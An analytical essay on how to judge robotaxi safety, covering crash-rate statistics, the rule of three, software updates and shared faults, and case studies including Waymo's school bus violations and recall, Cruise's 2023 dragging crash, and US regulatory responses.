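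This does not refute Abdel-Aty and Ding. Jang looked at cars with no driver, filtered out trivial crashes and separated turns across traffic from other turns, and says the two results are not directly comparable. Jang also measured shares of crashes rather than rates, and a share can fall because other crashes have become more common. However, Waymo accounted for at least 79% of the driverless crashes, and its overall crash rate is well below that of human drivers. Turns across traffic therefore make up a smaller share of a smaller total, so they are probably among the things Waymo's cars do relatively well. The question about dawn and dusk is still unresolved, and Waymo could largely resolve it by publishing its mileage by hour and month.

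### Violations that cause no crash

A crash rate leaves out dangerous acts that happen to hurt nobody. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 100 stopped school buses, and each time has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. The chance that it hits no one is:

0.999^100 = 90%

After a fleet had made the same dangerous mistake 100 times, it would most likely still have no crashes on record. Counting violations would reveal the fault long before counting crashes would.

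Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, lists several kinds of behaviour that crash totals miss, such as driving the wrong way, blocking fire trucks and failing to stop for pedestrians in crosswalks. A reader commented on the article that human drivers also do many disruptive and damaging things that death counts leave out, and that Koopman in effect treated the drivers whom robotaxis replace as harmless. This is a fair objection to judging robotaxis by their violations alone. To tell whether robotaxis or human drivers are worse, researchers would need to count the same violations for both, for instance with cameras at the same junctions. A company can learn from its own cars' violations without knowing the human rate, because each one may reveal a fault it can fix.

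### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths matter most and are too rare to compare early. A simple rule gives the distance a fleet must cover without a fatal crash before the lack of one means much. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, choose n so that a fleet with rate r would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

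e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

n = 3 ÷ r

In 2024 Americans had 1.20 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the statistical rule of three, a fleet of automated cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, made the best-known estimates of this kind in 2016. According to Abdel-Aty and Ding, Kalra and Paddock found that proving automated vehicles reliable would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Showing a small improvement on human driving takes many more miles than showing a large one, because chance can easily produce a small difference. Scanlon and colleagues object that such estimates compare deaths with the number of a fleet's vehicles involved in fatal crashes, the same mismatch that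 The Argument found in Zipper's calculation.

Koopman applied the rule in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week. For a round human figure of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the rule requires 300 million miles without a fatal crash, which he calculated would take Waymo about 20 years. His arithmetic was right, but Waymo's mileage grew far faster than this estimate implied, reaching 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

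Waymo's cars had also been in two fatal crashes by then, so the rule for a clean record no longer applies. With two events, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3. In the areas IIHS studied, human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles:

6.3 × 45 million = 283 million miles

Waymo would therefore need to reach about 283 million miles without a third fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate was below the human rate. It was close to that total in June. Showing how much lower the rate is would take far more miles.

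The rule also applies to rare situations. If people crash four times per million miles when an officer directs traffic, an automated system would have to drive 750,000 miles in that situation without a crash to show that it crashes no more often than they do. If the situation makes up 0.1% of its driving, it would have to drive 750 million miles in all.

### Software changes

Adding up hundreds of millions of miles raises another difficulty, because many versions of the software drove them. Suppose a fleet has 1.28 crashes per million miles for 250 million miles, and then an update doubles the rate for the next 10 million:

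(250 × 1.28 + 10 × 2.56) ÷ 260 = 1.33 crashes per million miles

The all-time rate rises by only 4%, although the cars now on the road crash twice as often. An improvement would be just as hard to see. Scanlon and colleagues accept that an all-time total becomes less relevant to current performance as it grows.

Counting only the latest version solves this problem, but the company may replace that version before it has driven enough miles for a reliable result. It is also unclear how large a change must be to count as a new version. Scanlon and colleagues describe compromises, such as a rolling window that covers only recent miles or a total that gives those miles more weight. A window long enough to measure serious injuries will still mix several versions, so companies have to publish results for more than one window. They should also set the windows in advance so that they can't choose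 the one with the best result.

Rolling windows work well for a change that affects all driving. They are much less useful when an update improves driving in most situations but introduces a fault in a rare one, because the overall rate may fall while the new fault goes unnoticed.

### One fault in every car

Robotaxis running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas one human driver may judge correctly what another misjudges. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights in front of 1,000 human drivers, each with an independent 1% chance of crashing, about ten would crash. If the cars were instead robotaxis, and there was a 1% chance that their shared software contained a fault that made every car crash in a power cut, the expected number of crashes would also be ten, but the actual number would be either zero or 1,000.

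Real faults are less extreme, since the cars would meet the dark junctions at different speeds and in different traffic. But an average can still be a poor guide to a fleet's risk, because the fleets with and without the fault could have identical records before the power cut. The usual confidence intervals also assume that crashes are independent, so they are too narrow if many cars can fail together.

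Rare faults become more visible as a fleet grows. Koopman expects some rare problems to become regular ones with each tenfold increase in fleet size. At Waymo's recent pace of about 16 million miles a month, a situation that arises once every ten million miles would come up once or twice a month. With a fleet 100 times as large, it would come up about five times a day.

Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers can correct a fault in every car, while human drivers would each have to learn the lesson themselves. Koopman objects that the public mostly has to rely on the company's claim that a fix has worked.

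### When a hidden fault reaches the total

The human average also hides failure modes, since drunk and distracted drivers crash far more often than it suggests. Automated cars avoid many typical human crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% below the human rate. Anyone looking for situations in which robotaxis do worse than people should therefore also count those in which people do worse, as the overall rate already does.

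By that measure, the system in the first example is still a large improvement. Over a billion miles, people would have 4,000 crashes and the system about 1,300. The fault would cause about 100 crashes in a situation where people would have had four, but the system would prevent about 2,800 elsewhere. A fault that cancelled the whole benefit would be visible in the average, because it would raise the system's overall crash rate to the human rate.

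Smaller faults can still cause many crashes before the total reveals them. Suppose an update introduces the fault into a fleet that drives 16 million miles a month and would otherwise have about 19 crashes in that time. The fault adds about 1.6 a month. The excess stands out clearly only when it reaches about twice the random variation in the running total:

1.6 × months = 2 × √(19 × months), so months ≈ 30

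By then the fault would have caused nearly 50 crashes. If it had been in the software from the start, there would be no earlier rate to compare with, and the total might never reveal the fault.

Someone who read the crash reports could notice the fault much sooner. The fleet would have about three crashes involving police officers directing traffic every two months, whereas human drivers would have one every 16 months over the same distance. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes incident reports, which make safety events visible, from studies that divide crashes by mileage, which allow stronger comparisons. Incident reports are better for finding a particular fault, though they are a poor way to judge whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers overall.

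This depends on someone reading the reports and on the reports containing the relevant facts. Teoh and colleagues, who read hundreds of them, call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang's language model can process thousands, but it relies on descriptions written by the companies. The damage in 26 crashes showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this from the description in only seven of them.

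## Robotaxi failures that a careful driver would avoid

Robotaxis sometimes fail in situations that careful drivers handle easily. Waymo's cars have driven past school buses while children were getting on or off, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured woman along a street. Such failures barely affect a crash rate, because they are rare or happen to hurt nobody. Three questions help in judging them:

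- Would a careful driver have avoided the failure?
- Do actual drivers avoid it?
- How often does the system fail per encounter, meaning each time it meets the situation?

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in every specific situation, and that its operator should keep it away from situations where it can't be. Waymo usually compares its cars with actual drivers instead. Both comparisons need the rate of incidents per encounter, because a growing fleet can have more incidents even as each car improves.

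### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop on a two-lane road with no median when a school bus is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta, facing the right-hand side of a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and passed the extended stop sign on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing a media report. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought they had very likely done this before.

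The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to review video from its bus cameras. Its bus drivers had reported no trouble with Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the video showed 19 violations between August 19 and November 14, according to the station's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

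Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to Waymo on November 20. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), they put the average at 1.5 violations a week and described a Waymo that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. They demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school, but Waymo declined.

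Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. The company had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. This feature did not cause the fault until a release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

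This explanation probably covers only some of the violations. Koopman points out that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed, and Austin's director of school transport said the same of some. The dates also fit the explanation poorly. Austin's earliest violation came in the first week of classes in August, and Atlanta's schools told Blad (2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*) that they had recorded nine since May 2025. In its recall report, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, although Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then.

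### The fix and the violations after it

Waymo reassured the district in a letter of November 5 that updates were in place, but it installed the corrected software on its cars between that day and November 17. The reassurance was premature, as five of the 19 violations in Austin came after the letter. Those five do not show that the fix failed, because the last happened on November 14 and the cars involved may still have been waiting for it.

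On November 24, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at school times and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. In the announcement, Waymo said it believed the new software had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also cited the company's record of 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, an average that is not specific to school buses.

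A Waymo with the new software had already passed a school bus by then. This happened on December 1, when the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Early that month, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests. "After that, they had another two or three violations," the transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On December 19, a Waymo drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

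The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, although Blad reports 23. There were five violations in the eight weeks after the rollout, which is below the old rate of 1.5 a week, but the difference could easily be chance. Schools were closed for about three of those weeks, so the old rate would have produced only about eight violations.

### The remote assistant's answer

The violation of January 12, 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Just before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

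A Waymo's software sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms. One more car followed it, and nobody was hurt.

The software had been right to stop, so correcting its rule about blocking buses could not have prevented this violation. The mistake was made by a remote assistant in Michigan. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, however, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It has not said what the assistant could see, how long the assistant looked, or how many other cars were waiting for answers. The assistant may have been complacent, or the picture may have been poor. Waymo had also designed the system so that one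 wrong answer from an assistant could let a correctly stopped car proceed.

A careful driver would have waited, since the bus's lights and stop arms were in plain view. But five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus had human drivers.

### NHTSA's query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency is examining whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

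Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. If the total includes Austin's first 19 violations, at least 20 more must have followed the fix, several times as many as Austin had announced by January. But NHTSA may have counted more broadly than the district, because its investigation also covered cars that passed a bus just as the stop arm began to extend.

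The query shows that the fix did not end the problem, but the fix may still have helped. The rollout ended only about 13 weeks after Austin's school year began, and the query came almost a year after the rollout. The fleet also drove more miles per month in 2026. Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the fix even if each car had become much less likely to pass a bus.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is better evidence of improvement than the company's earlier assurances, because at the old rate Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in the roughly 20 weeks that schools were open between March and the query. But some violations may have gone uncited, since a citation requires someone to record the car and police to issue the ticket. If both Waymo and NHTSA are right, most of the incidents after the fix happened before March or drew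 no citation.

### Whether people do better around school buses

Americans pass stopped school buses illegally about 39 million times a year, by an estimate from the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services. The association asks bus drivers to count violations on a single day and scales up the result. School Transportation News' *Illegal school bus passing numbers indicate decrease still too many* describes the survey for the 2025–26 school year, in which 101,334 bus drivers, about 26% of the national total, reported 56,024 illegal passes:

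56,024 ÷ 0.262 × 180 school days = about 38.5 million a year

The estimate shows that human drivers commonly pass stopped school buses. It does not measure the share of drivers who fail to stop, because nobody counted those who did. The survey is also hard to reconcile with camera records. Texas bus drivers reported 1.3 illegal passes per bus on one day in April 2024, according to TexEdNews' *Survey*. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 a year on 519 buses, or about one per bus every 13 school days. Austin's drivers may be unusually good, or the district may count only clear violations.

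In January 2026 Peña said that Waymo's cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that he was confident they did better than human drivers. NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has not made its answer public, and no one has published a failure rate per encounter for its cars or for human drivers in the same cities.

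The estimated violation rate depends heavily on that answer. If "thousands" means 5,000 encounters a week, and Austin's 200 or so cars, about 6.5% of the recalled fleet, had 6.5% of them, those cars met about 325 stopped buses a week. At 1.5 violations a week, that would be one in every 217 encounters. If they met only 50 stopped buses a week, the rate would be one in 33. Some human drivers would probably do better than either rate and some worse, but a more precise comparison isn't possible without a violation rate for human drivers.

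Koopman compared violations per vehicle instead. The 24 violations by about 200 Waymos came to 12 for every 100 cars, while he estimated that human drivers had about one for every 100. Robotaxis drive much more than private cars, however. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's fleet at about 2,000 cars and its driving at two million miles a week, which is 1,000 miles per car. A private car driven 12,000 miles a year covers about 230. Adjusting for that:

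12 ÷ (1,000 ÷ 230) = 2.8

By this crude measure, Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses about three times as often per mile as people did. Waymo's violations came in five months, so the gap would be wider if the human violations covered a full year. It could narrow or disappear if robotaxis spend more of their time on streets with school buses than human drivers do. The calculation is inconclusive, but it does not support Waymo's claim to be better than people during that period.

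Koopman also argues that people learn from tickets faster than Waymo did. An Austin police official said that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get another ticket. This is weak evidence of learning, because if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a semester, about 99% of those ticketed would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing from the first.

A careful driver would have avoided nearly all of these violations. No collision occurred, but traffic must stop for a school bus because a child may step out where a driver cannot see.

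### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise said in its recall filing that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to move out of traffic after that kind of crash. The company recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one.

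Even a careful driver might have hit the woman, because she landed in front of the Cruise robotaxi with almost no warning. But the robotaxi then dragged her, and Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an attentive driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Most actual drivers would probably have stopped too, although some do flee crashes. People land in front of robotaxis too rarely for anyone to estimate how often the cars would drag someone in that situation.

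Cruise made matters worse in its dealings with regulators. Its first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Employees showed California officials video of the crash but did not mention that the car had moved off again, and a poor internet connection may have kept the officials from seeing that part. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, among other failings.

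California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, Blad recounts, after deciding that the company's cars could not operate safely without a human driver. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

A few months before the crash, Cruise had bought full-page newspaper advertisements headlined "Humans are terrible drivers". Nothing shows that this belief led employees to play down the dragging.

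### Poles, gates and flooded roads

Waymo has recalled its software for several other failures. The table summarises its filings and NHTSA's recall notices.

| Situation | What went wrong | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| A pickup truck on tow, facing backwards and at an angle (Phoenix, December 2023) | The software predicted the wrong path for the pickup because it pointed a different way from the tow truck | Corrected the prediction software |
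| A wooden utility pole in an alley (Phoenix, May 2024) | The software gave the pole a low "damage score", and the map showed no hard edge between it and the roadway | Changed how the software treats poles, and updated the map |
| Chains, gates and similar barriers (16 collisions from 2022 to 2024) | The software did not reliably avoid thin or hanging barriers | Installed new software by the end of 2024 |
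| Standing water on faster roads (recalled in 2026) | A car could slow down and then drive into the water | Tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure |
| Closed construction zones on freeways (recalled in 2026) | A car could enter the zone and continue at speed | Restricted freeway driving while it developed new software |

Two Waymos with the same software hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other.

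A careful driver would have avoided all five hazards in ordinary conditions. In 2024, NHTSA investigated Waymo's collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and said that some involved clearly visible objects that it would expect a competent driver to avoid. Human drivers do hit poles and barriers, usually because they are distracted, drunk or going too fast, and some drown after driving into floodwater.

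The flooding recall illustrates Koopman's advice to keep a system away from what it cannot handle. According to NHTSA, by April 20, 2026, Waymo had changed where and in what weather its cars could drive, although the permanent remedy was still in development. NHTSA also reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving to keep its cars away from construction zones. In Austin, however, Waymo refused to suspend service for about eight hours on school days to keep its cars away from school buses.

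None of these filings gives a rate per encounter.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. California drivers must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo said its software followed this rule but sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that replies came slowly, and some robotaxis stood still at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

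The software was too cautious at the dark traffic lights, rather than mistaking them for green ones, and Waymo had planned for too few requests from its cars at one time. A careful driver would have stopped, waited for a turn and gone through. Many human drivers also struggle at dark junctions, but Waymo's cars all had to wait for the same group of people to answer them.

Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Companies rarely publish such counts, but Waymo did not say at how many of those junctions a car had held up traffic, so the failure rate is still unknown. Waymo later updated its software to account for regional power cuts, so that its cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. The change should reduce the backlog, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had considered worthwhile.

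### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo with no one inside hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Waymo maintains that the crash would have been worse if a person had been driving.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into the next street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the street between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her with its front right corner.

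Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the difference matters a great deal, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed:

(14 ÷ 6)² = 5.4

The car would have hit her with less than a fifth of the energy.

The claim is plausible as far as it goes. For a car that brakes hard after a delay:

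impact speed² = starting speed² − 2 × braking rate × (distance available − starting speed × reaction time)

At a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, a car travels 1.3 metres while slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph, and 3.6 metres while slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph. To have the extra 2.3 metres, the Waymo would have had to start braking about 0.3 seconds sooner than the person. Software with a clear view of the girl could well brake that much sooner.

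But the model starts with the human driver already going 17 mph beside a line of cars outside a school, and a careful person might have approached more slowly. If the modelled driver takes one second to react, the 14 mph result implies that about 8.9 metres were available. A driver doing 13 mph with the same reaction time would travel 5.8 metres before braking and 2.4 metres while braking, and so would stop after 8.2 metres without hitting her.

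This calculation simplifies the crash, because the girl was moving and a slower car would have reached the spot later. But it still shows why the answer depends on the starting speed. Waymo compared how quickly the software and a person would react once the girl appeared, but left out whether a person would have slowed down before then.

NHTSA is investigating that omission. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency asks whether the car used appropriate caution, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children around. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there. However, a 15 mph zone ended only about 40 feet before that point, which a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The NTSB has not said how fast the Waymo was going when it left the slower zone.

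Peer reviewers assessed the model, but Waymo itself applied it to this crash and announced the result within five days. Outsiders could check the 14 mph figure only if they knew when the girl first became visible, how quickly the modelled driver reacted and how hard that driver braked.

It is therefore still unclear whether a careful driver would have avoided this crash, though one would have avoided the school bus violations. Many real drivers would have hit her, and some would have been going faster than 17 mph. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times its cars had driven through school zones, but the public copy of Waymo's reply does not include the number.

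### Who caused the serious crashes

Most of Waymo's serious crashes seem to have been other people's fault. A journalist at Understanding AI read Waymo's reports on 38 crashes from July 2024 to February 2025 that involved a reported injury or an inflated airbag (*After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*). The journalist judged that 34 were mostly or entirely the fault of others, one was clearly Waymo's fault, and three had no clear fault either way.

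In 16 of those 34 crashes, the Waymo was stopped. In another eight, a vehicle hit a moving Waymo from behind. In five, someone veered or drove into the Waymo's path, for example by running a red light. Three happened when a passenger opened a door into a passing car or bicycle. In the last two, the Waymo may not have touched anyone.

In the crash that was clearly Waymo's fault, one of its cars in Los Angeles hit a plastic crate and pushed it in front of a scooter, whose rider fell. Like the gates and chains in the other collisions, the crate was something a careful driver would probably have steered around or stopped for. In the three crashes where fault was unclear, another vehicle turned left across the Waymo's path.

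Even if Waymo caused all four, it would have been at fault in 11% of these crashes. When two human drivers collide, the average driver bears about half the blame. The comparison favours Waymo, but the company supplied most of the descriptions, and the other people involved might have described the crashes differently.

Insurance claims are a partial check, because outsiders decide whether to file them and adjusters decide who was liable. Waymo and Swiss Re studied 25 million driverless miles through July 2024. They found two injury claims that might succeed, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers, and nine successful or pending property damage claims, compared with 78 expected for human drivers.

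A driver can be legally blameless and still have had a chance to avoid the crash, by leaving more room or noticing that another driver was not going to stop. Written reports seldom contain enough detail to tell whether the driver had that chance. In the three door crashes, the passengers may have been to blame, and Waymo has a system that alerts them to approaching traffic. But a careful taxi driver might have stopped closer to the kerb or told the passenger to wait for the cyclist.

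## Whether a lower crash rate justifies less scrutiny

A good crash record might make companies, regulators and the public look less carefully for faults, much as uneventful miles can make a driver watch the road less. There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Waymo and its supporters have sometimes answered questions about a particular fault by citing the average crash rate, but US regulators have kept investigating and much of the public is still wary. People who accept the same statistics disagree about whether a low crash rate would justify less scrutiny.

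### How companies use the average

In December 2025 an interviewer for National Public Radio raised reports of Waymo's cars making illegal U-turns and passing stopped school buses. According to NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Waymo replied in writing that its data showed it was improving road safety where it operates. That is probably true, but it does not address the reports about school buses. When Waymo announced its school bus recall, its chief safety officer had similarly cited a low rate of pedestrian injuries.

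Such replies are weak evidence of how hard a company's engineers look for faults, and Waymo did recall the software. Better evidence is that NHTSA learned of the fault from a media report, and Austin's school district found most of its cases on its own bus cameras. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks whether the fault was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had either missed it or left it alone until the publicity began. If it was new, Waymo's testing had failed to catch it, and the miles its cars had driven safely on earlier software were a poor predictor of how they would behave around buses.

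According to Waymo's recall report, the fault came from a software release from August 2025, so it was probably at least partly new. Waymo's testing therefore missed a dangerous fault that outsiders then found. Complacency could explain the failure to catch it, but so could the difficulty of testing for rare situations. No public evidence shows that good crash statistics led anyone at Waymo to test less.

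### What regulators have loosened and tightened

NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rules in June 2025. Companies used to have one day to report some crashes and now have five, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. They also no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported, and the agency set a property-damage threshold for reporting minor crashes. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, who wanted companies to spend less time on unnecessary process and America to be more welcoming to automated driving. He was arguing for faster development and did not claim that low crash rates had made the reports unnecessary.

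Teoh and colleagues welcomed the damage threshold because it would leave researchers fewer trivial crashes to sort through. Losing reports of those crashes hardly affects comparisons of crash rates, but it may make faults harder to find, because a harmless bump against a gate or chain can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

The reporting order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. Companies continued to report crashes after that date.

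In other respects, NHTSA has become stricter. On July 8, 2026, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that he called this a "functional insufficiency" and planned to meet the companies within weeks. In the letter, NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A car that blocks an ambulance usually hits nothing, so crash rates leave out most failures of this kind. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also sees scrutiny increasing along with innovation.

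Morrison is also planning safety standards for how driverless cars behave, with tests to measure their performance. He hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will ever drive, and may drop the one for mirrors. Removing the pedal does not weaken scrutiny of the software, but more driverless cars may be on the road before the new tests are ready.

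Some weaknesses in oversight predate the crash statistics. Koopman notes that the NTSB rated federal responses to several of its recommendations on automated vehicles as unacceptable, including one from 2015. Waymo had not yet published a large crash comparison then, so a reassuring average crash rate cannot be the original cause of these weaknesses.

California's rules have a similar history. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a proposal from San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA), says companies with test permits had to report mileage, crashes and disengagements to the state's motor vehicle department. The department stopped requiring these reports once a company had a permit for commercial deployment. A second state agency asked for mileage, citations and stoppages, but companies redacted much of what they filed. Neither agency had set a minimum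 standard of safe performance.

Law professors Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley point out that governments still demand more from developers of automated cars than from ordinary drivers, including more crash reports and, in some states, more insurance. But in *Regulating Robotaxis*, they also warn that new requirements will become harder to impose if robotaxis become popular. A good safety record could weaken regulation this way even if officials stayed alert, because voters and companies would resist new rules.

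Overall, the evidence does not suggest that low crash rates have made federal regulators complacent. Regulators have relaxed some rules to help the industry, but recalls, investigations and planned standards have increased scrutiny of how the cars behave.

### A wary public

Surveys suggest that crash statistics have not reassured most Americans. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* cites an AAA survey from early 2025 in which a majority feared self-driving technology. Yoshida and Koopman quote a J.D. Power study that found a "persistent gap" between awareness of automation and expectations of safety and transparency. They add that the gap is growing, though the line they quote supports only that it persists. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) lists efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington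 state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C.

Someone can distrust robotaxis without knowing anything about their faults, so fear is not the same as scrutiny. People who ride in robotaxis may also feel differently from those who answer surveys. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan suggested to Zipper that passengers might skip their seat belts because they assume nothing will happen. Of the 33 occupied Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, five (15%) had at least one unbelted occupant. Without a comparable figure for taxis, this does not show that the occupants were unbelted because they trusted the software.

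Even strong supporters of the technology have asked for more data. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026), published by the Progressive Policy Institute in January, describes Waymo's favourable results and then proposes a federal transparency framework. Twenty clinicians signed an open letter in May 2026 asking governments to remove "unwarranted regulatory barriers" to robotaxis, but also to require standardised safety data from every company.

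### The argument for deploying on the average

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised that letter. Slotkin treats crashes as a public health problem that kills more than 100 Americans a day. He told NPR that Waymo's cars had over 90% fewer of the most serious kinds of crash, and that automated driving might eliminate crashes as a leading cause of death. He thinks a treatment with such good results would deserve urgent support.

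Slotkin's figures come from Waymo and measure injuries and collisions, not deaths. He assumes results from Waymo's cities would hold nationwide. He co-founded a venture firm that invests in healthcare, but says nobody pays him for this advocacy and he has no financial interest in any automated-vehicle company.

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, is the best-known estimate of the lives that would be lost by delaying automated cars. Kalra and Groves modelled 500 possible futures, varying how quickly people adopted automated cars, how quickly the cars improved, how much people drove and how safe ordinary cars became. They compared allowing automated cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The table gives two of their scenarios.

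| | Early introduction | Delayed introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First year on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Years until automated cars drive 80% of US miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this scenario, introducing automated cars early saves about 520,000 more lives than waiting. The cars start preventing deaths 20 years sooner, and they learn from the miles they drive, so by 2035 they are about 90% safer than human drivers. Over 15 years, early introduction saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, waiting did not save more lives under any of the conditions.

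The model depends on the assumption that cars need widespread use to improve quickly. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves accept that waiting would lead to few additional deaths if the cars could become much safer without widespread use, but they consider that implausible. Waymo seems to have done it, with about 80% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Its cars drive only about one in every 17,000 miles that Americans drive, or 16 million miles a month.

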